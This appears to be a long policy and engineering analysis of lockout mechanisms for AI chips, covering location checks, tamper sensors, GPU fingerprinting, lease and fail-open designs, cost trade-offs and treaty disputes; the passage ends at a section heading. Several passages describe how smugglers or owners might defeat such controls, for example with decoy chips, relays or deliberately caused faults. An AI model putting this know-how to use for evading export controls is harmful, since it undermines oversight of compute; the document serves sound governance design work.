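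A failed check does much less harm when it only prompts an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose timing checks as a first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the pending US bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. Even so, a false rejection rate of one in 1,000 would produce 100 false leads per round of checks in a fleet of 100,000 chips, far more than inspectors could follow up. CSET recommends a testing period in which companies try the methods they prefer before regulators mandate any one of them. This period could supply reply times from honest chips on busy networks, which the simulation lacks.

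### Tamper sensors that react to cold, static and flat batteries

Tamper sensors have a longer record than location checks, though not on AI chips. Banks keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which are cards or boxes that erase the keys if somebody tries to open them. Payment terminals in shops have similar sensors, and ordinary accidents can set off the tamper response in both kinds of device.

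IBM's 4769 card is one of the most secure modules on the market. Smith, Arnold and Kisley (2021) explain in *Operational Management Manual for the CEX7* that it erases its secrets within 100 nanoseconds if something disturbs its protective mesh, the temperature or voltage is extreme, or it loses both external and battery power. After that it can only run diagnostics. IBM (2021) warns customers that "tampering or accident" can trigger the sensors and that there is no recovery. A location check can wait for another reply, but the card has hardly any time for a second measurement. It reacts this quickly to beat an attacker, so an accident can also disable an honest owner's card before the reading can be checked.

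The temperature limits are imprecise. IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)* gives −38°C, plus or minus 3 degrees, as the temperature below which an older card permanently disables itself. A night at −37°C in an unheated truck might therefore disable only some of the cards in a crate.

Handling can also cause false lockouts. According to Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment*, static electricity from handling can accidentally decommission one of the company's cards, which has exposed decommissioning pins. Thales recommends turning off the decommissioning input if the customer doesn't use it, and since 2026 it has covered the exposed pin ends with silicone. Another Thales module treats removal from a computer as tampering. Thales' *Using Transport Mode to Avoid a Board Removal Tamper* describes a setting that suspends this response during a move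 if someone turns it on beforehand. In one version, the setting switches itself off at the next restart.

Routine maintenance and sensor failures can trigger tamper responses without an attack. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* says that customers who replace a fan tray with the mains power off must install the new tray within an hour, or the module will register a tamper event. For other Entrust modules, *Physical Security* lists sensor failure, along with abnormal temperature and voltage, among the events that make the modules erase their unprotected secrets.

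Payment terminals can lock for more ordinary reasons. Bank of America's *SP30 PIN Pad* (2025) lists a fall from a great height, a cracked shell, a missing screw, and extreme heat or cold as causes, and tells merchants to replace the locked device. PAX's *Why does my terminal say Attacked, Triggered, or PED Tampered?* says that a worn-out internal battery can produce the same message as an attack, and that the terminal then has to go back for repair.

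Nobody seems to have published rates for these false triggers, so designers of AI chips know many of the causes but have no rate to start from. There are reasons to expect a higher rate on AI chips than on key-storage cards. Petrie and Aarne suggest monitoring for radiation, lasers, voltage glitches, temperature and the rate of temperature change. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and its temperature can change quickly when a training job starts or stops. They also suggest a network of sensors that could each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker would have no single point to target, but each sensor would add its own false triggers. If each of ten sensors misfired on one chip in 100,000 per year, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about ten false triggers a year.

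A false trigger can also affect more chips when the enclosure is larger. Petrie and Aarne expect large enclosures to be quicker to deploy than small ones, and mention putting many chips or a whole rack inside one boundary. If one enclosure held a rack of 72 GPUs, the owner could lose all 72 to a single false trigger.

Some governance proposals would also expose the sensors to more handling. Avellar and Grunewald describe random return requests, under which an owner has to ship selected chips to a US embassy or similar office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in a battery-powered enclosure would have to be removed, driven by a courier and possibly carried in an unheated cargo hold without setting off its sensors.

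Makers of security modules have found several ways to reduce false triggers. According to Thales' *Tamper Events*, one Thales module only logs a warning when the temperature or voltage is mildly abnormal, and the warning clears itself if conditions return to normal. It halts at more extreme readings. Hafemann and Wade (2018), in *Tamper detection system*, a patent assigned to the payment company Square, describe a terminal that records its surroundings, works out which conditions set off the response by accident, and uses a custom profile to prevent it. The obvious risk is that a patient attacker could get the terminal used to the conditions of the attack. A designer could also require two sensors to agree. That would eliminate most random misfires, but an attacker would then need to silence only one of the two. (Whether a chip that detects tampering should destroy anything at all is a separate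 decision.)

### Recognizing a chip by its fingerprint

A location check has to establish which chip is replying. Otherwise a smuggler could extract a chip's key, move the chip abroad, and leave behind a decoy that answers with the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recognizing the chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to increment a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed, which differs between GPUs. The verifier supplies a random seed that alters the race, so a smuggler cannot replay an old answer.

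The researchers ran the program ten times with each of two seeds on 24 rented NVIDIA H200s, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered fingerprints and the other two as tests. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the right chip in 98.8% of tests (95% confidence interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). When the verifier used the better match of two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

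If those errors carried over to a fleet of 100,000 chips, each check based on a single run would misidentify about 1,200 honest chips. Even the perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 1.5%, or 1,500 chips. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because they match what 480 independent runs would give, but these runs came from only 24 chips. If one H200 in 50 had an unstable fingerprint, a sample of 24 would include none of them about 62% of the time.

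The experiment's task was also slightly easier than a lock's, because picking the closest of 24 registered chips requires no cut-off. A lock would need to decide whether a fingerprint is close enough to the one on file, and Tee and Happel note that fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally vary a lot. They have not yet established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a power cycle, aging or a change of temperature, and they suggest registering each chip under a range of conditions if it does not. A driver update might conceivably alter the race on every chip at once, and then the whole fleet would fail.

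Each run of the program takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to as much as 2,900 kilometres of distance. A compliant chip that ran the program slightly slowly could appear to be on another continent.

### From one chip to a fleet of 100,000

Large training runs are the hardest case because they usually need every chip at once. In ordinary synchronized training, if one GPU fails, all the others have to restart from the last saved copy of the model. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, and that a restart takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves as little as 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%.

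Suppose each of those GPUs also had to pass an hourly location check with a false-rejection rate of one in 1,000. The check would wrongly reject about 100 chips every hour. If a single rejection stopped a chip and the verifier spread its checks evenly over the hour, a chip would stop about every 36 seconds, and the job could never complete a restart.

A longer lease solves this if misses are independent. If each lease covers three rounds, a chip stops only after three misses in a row, which has a probability of 0.001^3, or one in a billion. The table uses Meta's rate of one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, as the comparison.

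| Misses in a row that stop a chip | Chips stopped per hourly round | Stops per day | Compared with Meta's 80 failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,400 | 30 times as many |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 3% more |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0024 (one in 14 months) | Negligible |

Requiring three failed checks in a row before locking lets a smuggled chip run for two more hours. The lock would rarely trigger for a chip behind a 150-kilometre relay, which would fail three checks in a row only about 2% of the time. The verifier would have to rely on the nine-miss test to catch that chip.

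In Petrie's embedded off-switch, one failed security block can lock the whole chip. If a chip has 10,000 blocks that must all work, limiting permanent false lockouts to 1% of chips over their lifetime requires each block to have a lifetime failure probability below about one in a million. That probability includes every fault that permanently shuts a block that should be open, from a worn transistor to a stuck random number generator. The limit is much easier to meet if the chip can do without one block, for example by routing work around the unit that the block controls. Two blocks would then have to fail before the chip stopped, so each block's failure probability could be about 15 in a million. An attacker would gain very little from being able to ignore one block in 10,000.

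### When misses come together

All these calculations multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. There are two common ways this assumption can be wrong.

Some chips may miss far more checks than others. A miss rate of one in 1,000 could mean that every chip misses occasionally, or that 200 of the 100,000 chips sit behind a bad switch and miss half their checks while the rest never miss. In the second case, each of the 200 chips has a one-in-eight chance of missing three checks in a row, so about 25 would be stopped in any given round, compared with 0.0001 in the table. Meta's records show a similar pattern on a job with about 32,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven machines.

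A single fault may instead affect every chip. Suppose a site has a ten-hour network fault about once every 11 years. If chips miss one check in 1,000 overall, this fault causes only a tenth of the misses, and a test lasting a few months would probably not include one. With three-round leases, all 100,000 chips stop at the third missed check and stay stopped for about eight hours. Averaged over the 11 years, eight chips are stopped per round, 80,000 times as many as if misses were independent.

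The same applies to the security blocks. If all 10,000 contain the same design error, being able to work without one of them doesn't help the chip. Batteries in tamper enclosures could also fail together, because the batteries in a batch of chips stored in a warehouse for two years may run down at about the same time. Meta had a similar failure in its storage when a firmware bug put a growing number of solid-state drives into read-only mode.

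### Drunk-driver detection and the problem of rare offenders

US regulators have already faced a lock of this sort in cars. In 2021, Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years. In a January 2024 advance notice, NHTSA listed avoiding false positives among the unsolved technical problems. Its February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, explains why it had still not issued a rule.

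Americans make an estimated 227 billion car trips a year. NHTSA calculates that even a drunk-driving detection system with 99.9% accuracy could make millions to tens of millions of errors annually, either stopping sober drivers or failing to stop drunk ones. If anything, this is too low, since 0.1% of 227 billion is 227 million. The agency knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9% accuracy, and it has not decided what accuracy it would require.

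NHTSA's figures also show that when offenders are rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong in most of the cases it flags. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. A detector that caught all of them but wrongly stopped one sober trip in 1,000 would stop more sober trips than drunk ones. Location checks on AI chips could have the same problem. If ten chips in a fleet of 100,000 were smuggled, and all ten failed a location check that 100 legitimate chips also failed, only one in 11 failures would be a smuggled chip.

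The agency has a strong reason to act, because crashes involving a drunk driver killed 12,429 people in 2023. Before it does, it still wants a low error rate and a test procedure objective enough that a manufacturer can know in advance whether a car will pass. It is also studying how the car should respond, since stopping in a traffic lane could be dangerous. NHTSA already supports breath-test ignition locks for people with a drunk-driving conviction. Those people are much more likely than other drivers to drive drunk, so a larger share of the lockouts will be correct. A regulator could similarly start by applying lockouts only to chips that go to destinations with a record of smuggling.

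A false lockout in a car strands one driver, whereas a single stopped chip can interrupt 99,999 other chips.

### Turning this into a limit

Petrie and Aarne give no figure for acceptable false positives, but they roughly guess that a governance feature becomes a significant burden when it raises costs by 1 to 2% in typical scenarios, or by 5% where regulations demand it. One percent of a day is 14.4 minutes. With Meta's 10-minute restarts, and ignoring the work lost since the last saved copy, that allows a 100,000-chip job about one false stop a day. If each chip is checked hourly, no more than one check in 2.4 million can wrongly stop a chip. A lease that expires only after three misses would easily meet this limit if misses were independent.

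One stop a day would be hard to notice among ordinary failures. During the training of Llama 3, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a smaller cluster. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. Meta's rate is on the high side, but other estimates are not far off. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone. If each link lasted five years on average, the first link failure in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would come in less than half an hour.

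Permanent lockouts need a separate, much lower limit. The natural comparison is how often owners replace chips anyway, but published rates vary widely. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failures of 2 to 5% a month in its AI clusters, many of which required repair by the vendor. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs in which the operator physically replaced about 0.45% a year. The IBM figure presumably includes many faults that did not require replacing a GPU, so the lower rate is the fairer comparison for a lock that ruins the chip.

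At a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, an owner of 100,000 chips replaces 450 annually, or about 2,250 over five years. A lifetime lockout rate of 1% would add another 1,000 replacements. Holding permanent lockouts to a tenth of normal replacements would allow 45 a year. In Petrie's design, with no spare blocks, each block would then need a lifetime failure probability below about one in 4.4 million. No test of a few hundred chips could demonstrate a rate that low.

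The specification also needs a limit on how many chips any single fault may stop, because an average can hide a fault that stops everything at once. The layout of the training job suggests a sensible unit for this limit. To cope with ordinary failures, Salpekar and colleagues divide the 100,000 GPUs into replicas of several thousand, each within one data-center building or part of one. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, which cuts the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raises useful training time to 80%. This would help little if random lockouts stopped 100 chips at once, since those chips would be scattered across nearly every replica. But if each building had its own verifier, its own route to that verifier and its own cut-off, a network fault could stop the chips in one building while the rest of the job continued.

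## Choosing what the chip does when a check cannot be completed

Limits on false rejections don't help when a check gives no answer, which can happen when the network is down, the license memory is unreadable or the checking program has crashed. The chip must then either keep running (fail open) or stop (fail closed) without knowing whether its owner is authorized. There are good arguments for both, and most workable designs combine them by letting the chip run for a limited time before it stops.

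### The case for failing closed

The classic argument for refusing access by default comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight principles for designing secure systems, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They argued that a bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, so the bug is found quickly. A bug in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let in someone who should stay out, and nobody may ever notice.

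This fits chip locks well because an honest data center will report a stopped chip within minutes, while a smuggler whose chip keeps running on an expired license has no reason to report it.

The other main argument, made by Petrie, is that no "off" signal can reliably reach a shielded, disconnected chip. Petrie and colleagues add that the owner, who controls what information reaches the chip, could block any stop signal, so they consider an expiring license the only reliable remote off-switch. More generally, if faults unlock the chip, an owner who wants it unlocked has a reason to cause them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, therefore recommends that new chips work only if they can securely attest to their location, using a mechanism that nobody can switch off.

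Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is weaker for a fleet than for a single user, though. They call a wrongful refusal safe because people detect it quickly, but most of the harm may be done by the time anyone detects that 100,000 chips have stopped. They also count it as a security violation when an intruder stops authorized users from using a system. Another of their principles is to minimize machinery that all users depend on, and a lock with the same logic in every chip is machinery of that kind.

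### The case for failing open

Failing closed is safe only if stopping is safe. The Boeing 787's failsafe mode, for example, was safe when one generator control unit entered it but not when all four did at once.

NVIDIA made a similar point in its August 2025 statement against kill switches, calling them single points of failure. The company lists CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic management among the systems that contain its GPUs. It argues that good security is layered so that no single flaw can shut a system down. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

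The list somewhat overstates the danger, because the governance proposals concern data-center AI chips rather than the GPU inside a scanner. The Clipper chip is also an imperfect comparison, because it was meant to give the government access to messages, not to stop devices from working. But a hospital that uses a cloud service to read its scans can also depend on a data-center chip, and so can a university or an allied government. A single bug in the lock could lock out all three on the same day, and an ally might be unable to repair a lock that another country controls.

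### When Google's policy checks crashed

Google faced this choice after an outage on 12 June 2025. Its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, describes Service Control. This service helps check that each request to Google Cloud's programming interfaces is authorized and within the customer's quota.

On 29 May, Google added an extra quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The rollout caused no failures because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone made such a change, and the new policy had blank fields where the code expected data. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, followed a null pointer (a reference to data that isn't there) and crashed.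 It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built a "red button" to turn off the new check, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions then recovered, but in the large us-central1 region so many copies of the service restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, and some Google products took longer. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* puts the disruption at roughly seven hours, from just before 11 a.m. until after 6 p.m.

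The failed check was unrelated to whether the customers were entitled to use the service. Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests still go through when a check fails.

Failing open carries little risk for Google because few of its customers want the quota check to fail, and Google owns the machines. If somebody exceeds a quota during an hour without checks, Google can see it afterward and send a bill or close the account. A regulator facing an unwilling owner has none of these advantages, because the owner controls the building, the power and the network, would benefit from the failure, and could prolong it. A regulator also can't use an emergency off switch on chips it can't reach. Google's promise to fail open is therefore a poor argument for letting an AI chip run indefinitely without a completed check.

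Some of the Google case applies to chip locks. Google's existing streaming and infrastructure resources were not directly affected, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*, so customers whose machines were already running were much better off than those who needed new ones. A chip lock can protect running jobs in the same way by never interrupting one while the chip still has a valid permission. The lock can also avoid the crash loop by setting aside the license or policy it was reading when it crashed. Chips that recover together should each wait a random time before contacting the license server.

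Failing open needs a time limit even when the operator is cooperative. On 18 July 2025, a Google network in the us-east1 region failed open as designed but broke down when its information went stale, according to Google Cloud's *Mini Incident Report* (2025). The disruption lasted 1 hour 37 minutes.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons present an extreme version of the same conflict. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise, even after an accident, a theft or a crew's decision to act without orders. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one requirement often make the other harder to meet. A coded lock makes unauthorized use harder, but it can block a genuine order if the code doesn't arrive. For decades the US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles, partly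 because it worried that codes might not reach a submerged submarine in wartime.

US weapon designers use separate mechanisms for "never" and "always". For "never", they place switches called strong links in the firing circuit. These stay open until they receive a distinctive pattern of signals, which a lightning strike or short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Other components, called weak links, fail early in a fire, so the weapon becomes inoperable before the heat can make the strong links fail. Coded locks and the rule that two people must act together prevent unauthorized use. For "always", the military relies on duplicate components, regular tests of parts from the stockpile, and several routes for sending the order.

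A chip lock can use separate mechanisms for the two requirements in the same way. The signature check and the limited allowance serve the "never" requirement, and they can be strict. Spare licenses, a second issuing site and several ways of delivering a license serve the "always" requirement, and none of them requires the chip to accept a doubtful signature. It would be a mistake to try to meet both requirements with one mechanism, for example by making the signature check more forgiving.

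Petrie's off-switch paper says the security blocks must prevent unauthorized use without becoming a means of blocking legitimate use. But of the ten kinds of attack it analyzes, only two, deleting the authorizer's keys and disrupting the network, would mainly stop honest owners. According to the paper, flaws in the blocks could also prevent legitimate use, but the methods chip designers already use for other circuits should reduce that risk.

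"Always" is harder to achieve for AI chips than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear weapon sits unused for decades and needs permission once, but an AI chip needs permission for every hour of its working life, and each renewal can fail.

### Designs between open and closed

The longer a chip has been out of contact, the more likely it is to have been diverted. Suppose there are 100,000 authorized chips and 100 smuggled ones that never contact the regulator. At any moment, a fault is keeping one authorized chip in 1,000 out of contact, but only one in a million has been out of contact for more than a week. The chips out of contact at any moment are therefore 100 authorized and 100 smuggled, but practically all of those out of contact for more than a week are smuggled. Stopping chips after a minute without contact would stop as many authorized chips as smuggled ones, while waiting a week would stop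 hardly any authorized chips.

**Grace periods and leases** both give an honest owner time to repair a fault. A grace period begins when a check fails, so the firmware has to detect the failure and start a timer correctly when something is already wrong. It also has to add up the time across restarts, or the grace period might never end. With a lease, the chip already holds a signed permission that outlasts the fault, so the firmware doesn't have to do anything new when a check fails. Leases are therefore the better choice where the hardware supports them. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied the lease rule to reply times they had already recorded, no honest chip would have stopped for more than one round of checks.

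Choosing the length of a lease can involve a tradeoff, as NVIDIA's virtual GPU software shows. When customers run out of licenses because some are still assigned to machines that didn't shut down properly, NVIDIA recommends a shorter borrowing period. This frees licenses sooner, but it also reduces how long machines can keep their licenses if the license server fails.

**Reduced speed.** Version 16 of the same NVIDIA software slows an unlicensed machine after 20 minutes, capping its graphics at 15 frames per second. After 24 hours, it lowers the cap to 3 frames per second and stops general computation. NVIDIA's *Licensing* page describes stricter current rules for compute workloads, which cut performance to an idle level after the first 20 minutes. A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server reaches the same state when its grace period ends.

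An administrator who is asleep when a license fails might lose very little work under the version 16 rules but a whole night's work under the current ones. Slowing down a single chip can also disrupt a large training run, because every chip has to wait for the slowest. If one chip in 100,000 falls to half speed, the whole run does too, and after 20 minutes it has lost as much time as it would in one of Meta's 10-minute restarts. A chip that slows itself should therefore notify the operator at once, so that the operator can replace it.

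**Restricted use.** The baseline ruleset in FlexHEG applies the same idea more selectively. It would still allow small clusters and approved workloads after a license expires, so it would suit a hospital that runs one approved model. To use the small-cluster rule, though, a chip has to determine how many other chips it is connected to and how much data can leave the cluster. Ansari classes chip-level limits on networking as speculative. Petrie and colleagues note that it would be difficult to force owners to update the baseline, so it also has to be nearly free of bugs from the start.

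The chip can report an incomplete check and keep running. Saltzer and Schroeder compare systems that record violations instead of preventing them to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but the damage will show. They add that computers rarely use this approach because a clever attacker can erase the digital traces. Tamper-evident enclosures partly answer this objection, since the traces are physical. Reporting causes no false lockouts, but it requires somebody who can inspect the chip and punish the owner, so it is of little use against a smuggler nobody can find.

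**Permanent disablement.** Petrie and Aarne want permanent disablement for guarantees about future use, where an owner might break into the enclosure openly. That argument doesn't apply to a check that failed to finish, so a network outage or a crashed program should never lead to a blown fuse.

### A response for each cause

The table assumes a seven-day lease that the chip renews every day, so the lease normally has at least six days left. The outages at O2 and VMware suggest a minimum repair time of three days.

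| Cause | What the chip does | Time limit | Who can release the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Runs normally, warns the operator and keeps trying to renew | End of the current lease | The regulator or its backup site, with a license that arrives by any route |
| Bad signature on a new license | Refuses that license, keeps the current lease and logs the failed test | End of the current lease | The regulator, with a corrected license, or the maker, if the firmware is at fault |
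| Broken clock | Counts cycles from the last signed time and requests a new one | Three days, or the end of the lease if sooner | Any approved time server |
| Internal error | Restarts the check without the input that crashed it | Three days, or the end of the lease if sooner | The maker, with signed firmware, or the regulator, with an emergency license that a simpler backup program can read |
| Tamper signal | Stops and erases its signing key, but leaves the hardware intact | None: it stops at once | The maker and the regulator together, after an inspection |

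No fault in this table extends a permission. The chip only uses up time the regulator has already granted, so an owner gains nothing by causing repeated faults. A chip that has reached its limit stops reversibly, except after a tamper signal, when it also needs a new identity.

The chip does not penalize the owner for a bad signature, because it isn't evidence that the owner did anything wrong. Anyone who can send the chip a file can send one with a bad signature, and a genuine license may have been damaged in transit. If the clock is broken, the chip applies a shorter time limit because its own count of elapsed time may be far off.

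The tamper response is the hardest to settle. If the chip waited for confirmation, an intruder could use the delay to extract the key, but an immediate response will sometimes be triggered by cold during shipping or a flat battery. Erasing the key but sparing the hardware is a compromise that protects the key and means that, after a false alarm, the owner needs an inspection and loses some days of work but doesn't have to replace the chip. If a treaty requires destruction, the chip should at least wait for independent sensors to agree before it destroys itself, and the parties should accept that some honest owners will lose chips permanently.

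### What each policy costs

A rough calculation shows how the best time limit depends on what the lock is for. The assumptions are these:

- There are 100,000 authorized chips, and each hour that one of them is wrongly stopped costs $2, roughly the price of renting it.
- Once every two years, a fault prevents all checks for 10 hours. Once every 50 years, a fault prevents them for five days.
- At the start of the year, smugglers divert 100 other chips and keep them offline.
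- A chip with a lease always has nearly the full lease left when a fault begins.

If chips stop as soon as a check fails, each chip loses an average of 5 hours a year to short faults and 2.4 hours to long ones, for a total of 740,000 chip-hours, or $1.48 million. A 24-hour lease covers the short faults and the first day of the long ones, which reduces the loss to 192,000 chip-hours, or $384,000. A seven-day lease prevents the loss entirely. However, longer leases also let smuggled chips run longer. They run for a total of 2,400 chip-hours under the 24-hour lease, 16,800 under the seven-day lease and 876,000 if chips always fail open.

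The total then depends on the harm that an hour of unauthorized computation does:

| Policy | Harm of $2 an hour | Harm of $100 an hour | Harm of $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | $1.48 million | $1.48 million | **$1.48 million** |
| 24-hour lease | $389,000 | **$624,000** | $2.8 million |
| Seven-day lease | **$34,000** | $1.7 million | $16.8 million |
| Never stop | $1.75 million | $87.6 million | $876 million |

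The seven-day lease is cheapest when the harm is below about $27 an hour, the 24-hour lease is cheapest from there to about $457, and stopping at once is cheapest above that. If the only options were stopping at once and never stopping, stopping at once would be cheaper whenever the harm exceeded $1.69 an hour, so the choice would depend on a very uncertain number. All of these thresholds rise tenfold if smugglers divert only ten chips, or if a lost hour costs $20 because a hospital depends on the chip.

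Never stopping is not the cheapest policy anywhere in the table, but it can be if the authority might lose its keys for good. Suppose the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year and each chip is worth $30,000. The expected loss is then $3 million a year under every policy except never stopping, which becomes the cheapest when the harm is below about $3.50 an hour. A regulator with a modest aim, such as making smuggling less profitable, should therefore not introduce a lock that fails closed until it can reliably recover from losing its keys.

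The weakest assumption is that harm grows steadily with each hour. A seven-day lease prevents a month-long prohibited training run as surely as an instant stop does, but even a 24-hour lease is too long to prevent a cyberattack that takes an afternoon.

### When one state's lock stops another state's chips

A government whose chips suddenly stop may not be able to tell whether the cause is a bug or a rival withholding licenses. Governments are already suspicious of each other's hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in the summer of 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in its H20 chips. The company issued its statement against kill switches about a week later. Google's engineers found the cause of their outage in ten minutes, but they had full access to the failed system. Rival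 states would not have that access to each other's systems, so the search could take days in the middle of a crisis. A bug that stopped only one side's chips, perhaps because that side renewed its licenses first, would look especially deliberate.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third volume on FlexHEG, describes a treaty under which the suspicion would be reasonable. All the "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign every update to the rules, and each update lasts perhaps three months. If they fail to agree on the next one, every chip locks, so a single approver could hold out for concessions. In the most dangerous case, a state secretly frees its own chips from the lock, then refuses to sign and disables everybody else's.

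The same volume suggests that the first versions of the firmware might expire after only a month, so that owners quickly receive corrections. This would also create 12 deadlines a year when the firmware is least mature. The states could issue corrections just as often with a longer deadline.

To prevent a deadlock from stopping every chip, a smaller number of approvers could have the power to extend the current rules. Suppose there are five approvers, and each has a 2% chance of failing to sign by any given deadline, independently of the others. If all five must sign, there is a 9.6% chance of a lockout at each deadline, or about 33% a year with four deadlines. If any three can sign an extension, the chance falls to about 1 in 13,000 per deadline. (Political refusals are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be higher.)

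Extensions can be abused too. If one signature is enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centers. If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, two of them can refuse to sign until the third meets their demands. *International Security Applications* suggests keeping each state's signing key inside a device that numbers everything it signs, so that the state cannot secretly approve two conflicting versions, but leaves the details to further research.

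For individual licenses, the volume proposes that a signature from any one of several major states should be enough, so disabling a chip would require all of them to refuse. Petrie and colleagues similarly suggest that chips could trust location landmarks run by different states. Both would protect a small country or a company from any single power. But a major state that can release any chip can also release its own, so the lock would not bind the states that a treaty on advanced AI most needs to bind. For those states, the release has to depend on someone else's signature, which makes a false lockout look hostile.

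A treaty could reduce this conflict by giving each state a few emergency extensions for its own chips, say two a year of seven days each. The state would have to announce each extension, and the chips would count them. A state hit by a bug could restart its chips the same day and argue about the cause afterward, but its rivals would have to accept the risk that it would use the week to cheat. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 chips like the H100 can perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in a week, roughly what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. Whether that risk is tolerable depends on how much computation a dangerous system would need at the time.

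A state accused of withholding licenses has one good defense, which is to publish them. The signature on each license proves that the state issued it, and the license works only on the chip it names. Publishing them wouldn't rebut a charge that the state had planted the bug in the firmware.

The parties could also agree to verify each other's compliance without a lock, so that no error in the feature could stop a chip. *International Security Applications* argues that such an agreement would probably be more stable, mainly because a state that catches another cheating can abandon the limits without first having to unlock its own chips.

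## Proving the feature before release

A lock's developer has to show that it behaves as designed before it goes into a chip. An ordinary security review isn't enough, because a lock can keep out every attacker and still stop honest owners from using their chips.

### Five properties

The developer first has to define "working" precisely enough that a test or a proof could show the feature doesn't meet the definition. Five properties cover the false lockouts described so far.

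| Property | What the developer has to show | A bug that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | The chip never computes without authorization | An allowance wraps below zero and becomes huge |
| Unlocking | A valid license unlocks the chip within a stated time, say 10 seconds | The issuer drops a zero byte and spoils one license in 128 |
| Recovery | From every state the chip can reach, short of deliberate destruction, some valid input restores service | A mistaken license 255 makes the chip refuse all later ones |
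| Aging | No counter value or date within the service life changes the chip's decisions | The chip stops at 32,768 hours, like HPE's drives |
| Fault response | Each internal fault leads to the response the designer chose for it | A crashed check stops a chip whose lease has six days left |

The unlocking property needs its deadline because no test could refute it otherwise. Bourke (2023), in *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems*, distinguishes safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). The claim that a valid license will *eventually* unlock the chip is a liveness property, and a chip that is still locked after a year might still unlock later. Adding a deadline turns the claim into a safety property, which a test can refute by showing that the chip is still locked when the deadline passes.

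Recovery is awkward to check because it requires only that *some* input works. The practical approach is to write down one recovery procedure, such as "restart the chip, read the required license ID, and supply that license", and prove that it works from every state. If each license burns a fuse bit, the property can hold only for a stated number of licenses.

For aging, an engineer can put two copies of the lock side by side in a verification tool and feed them the same licenses. One copy starts with its uptime counter at zero and the other at any value up to, say, ten years. The two must always make the same decisions. (If the licenses carry dates, the tool has to shift those dates along with the second copy's clock.)

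Security reviews concentrate on enforcement, the property an attacker wants to break, but false lockouts break the other four properties. Petrie asks for thorough testing of every firmware version for vulnerabilities, and for outside auditors and red-teamers, since a chip maker may care more about low cost and about not disrupting customers. These are sensible precautions against weak enforcement, but a chip that never turned on would pass a review that looked only for vulnerabilities. The maker's worry about disrupting customers would also drive it to look for false lockouts.

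A security fix can create the need for new tests. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of the module that receives configuration requests in NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from NVIDIA. The researchers sent the module 31 requests with no proof of privilege, and 30 reached the accelerator's internal units (the other went to an unused address). The module accepts every request because its "ready" signal is permanently on. One of their suggested fixes is to make that signal depend on an authorization check. This would improve enforcement, but the check could also wrongly refuse authorized requests, which an always-on signal can't do. Anyone who adopted the fix would therefore also need to test that authorized requests still get through.

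### Checking a counter that takes 25 days to fail

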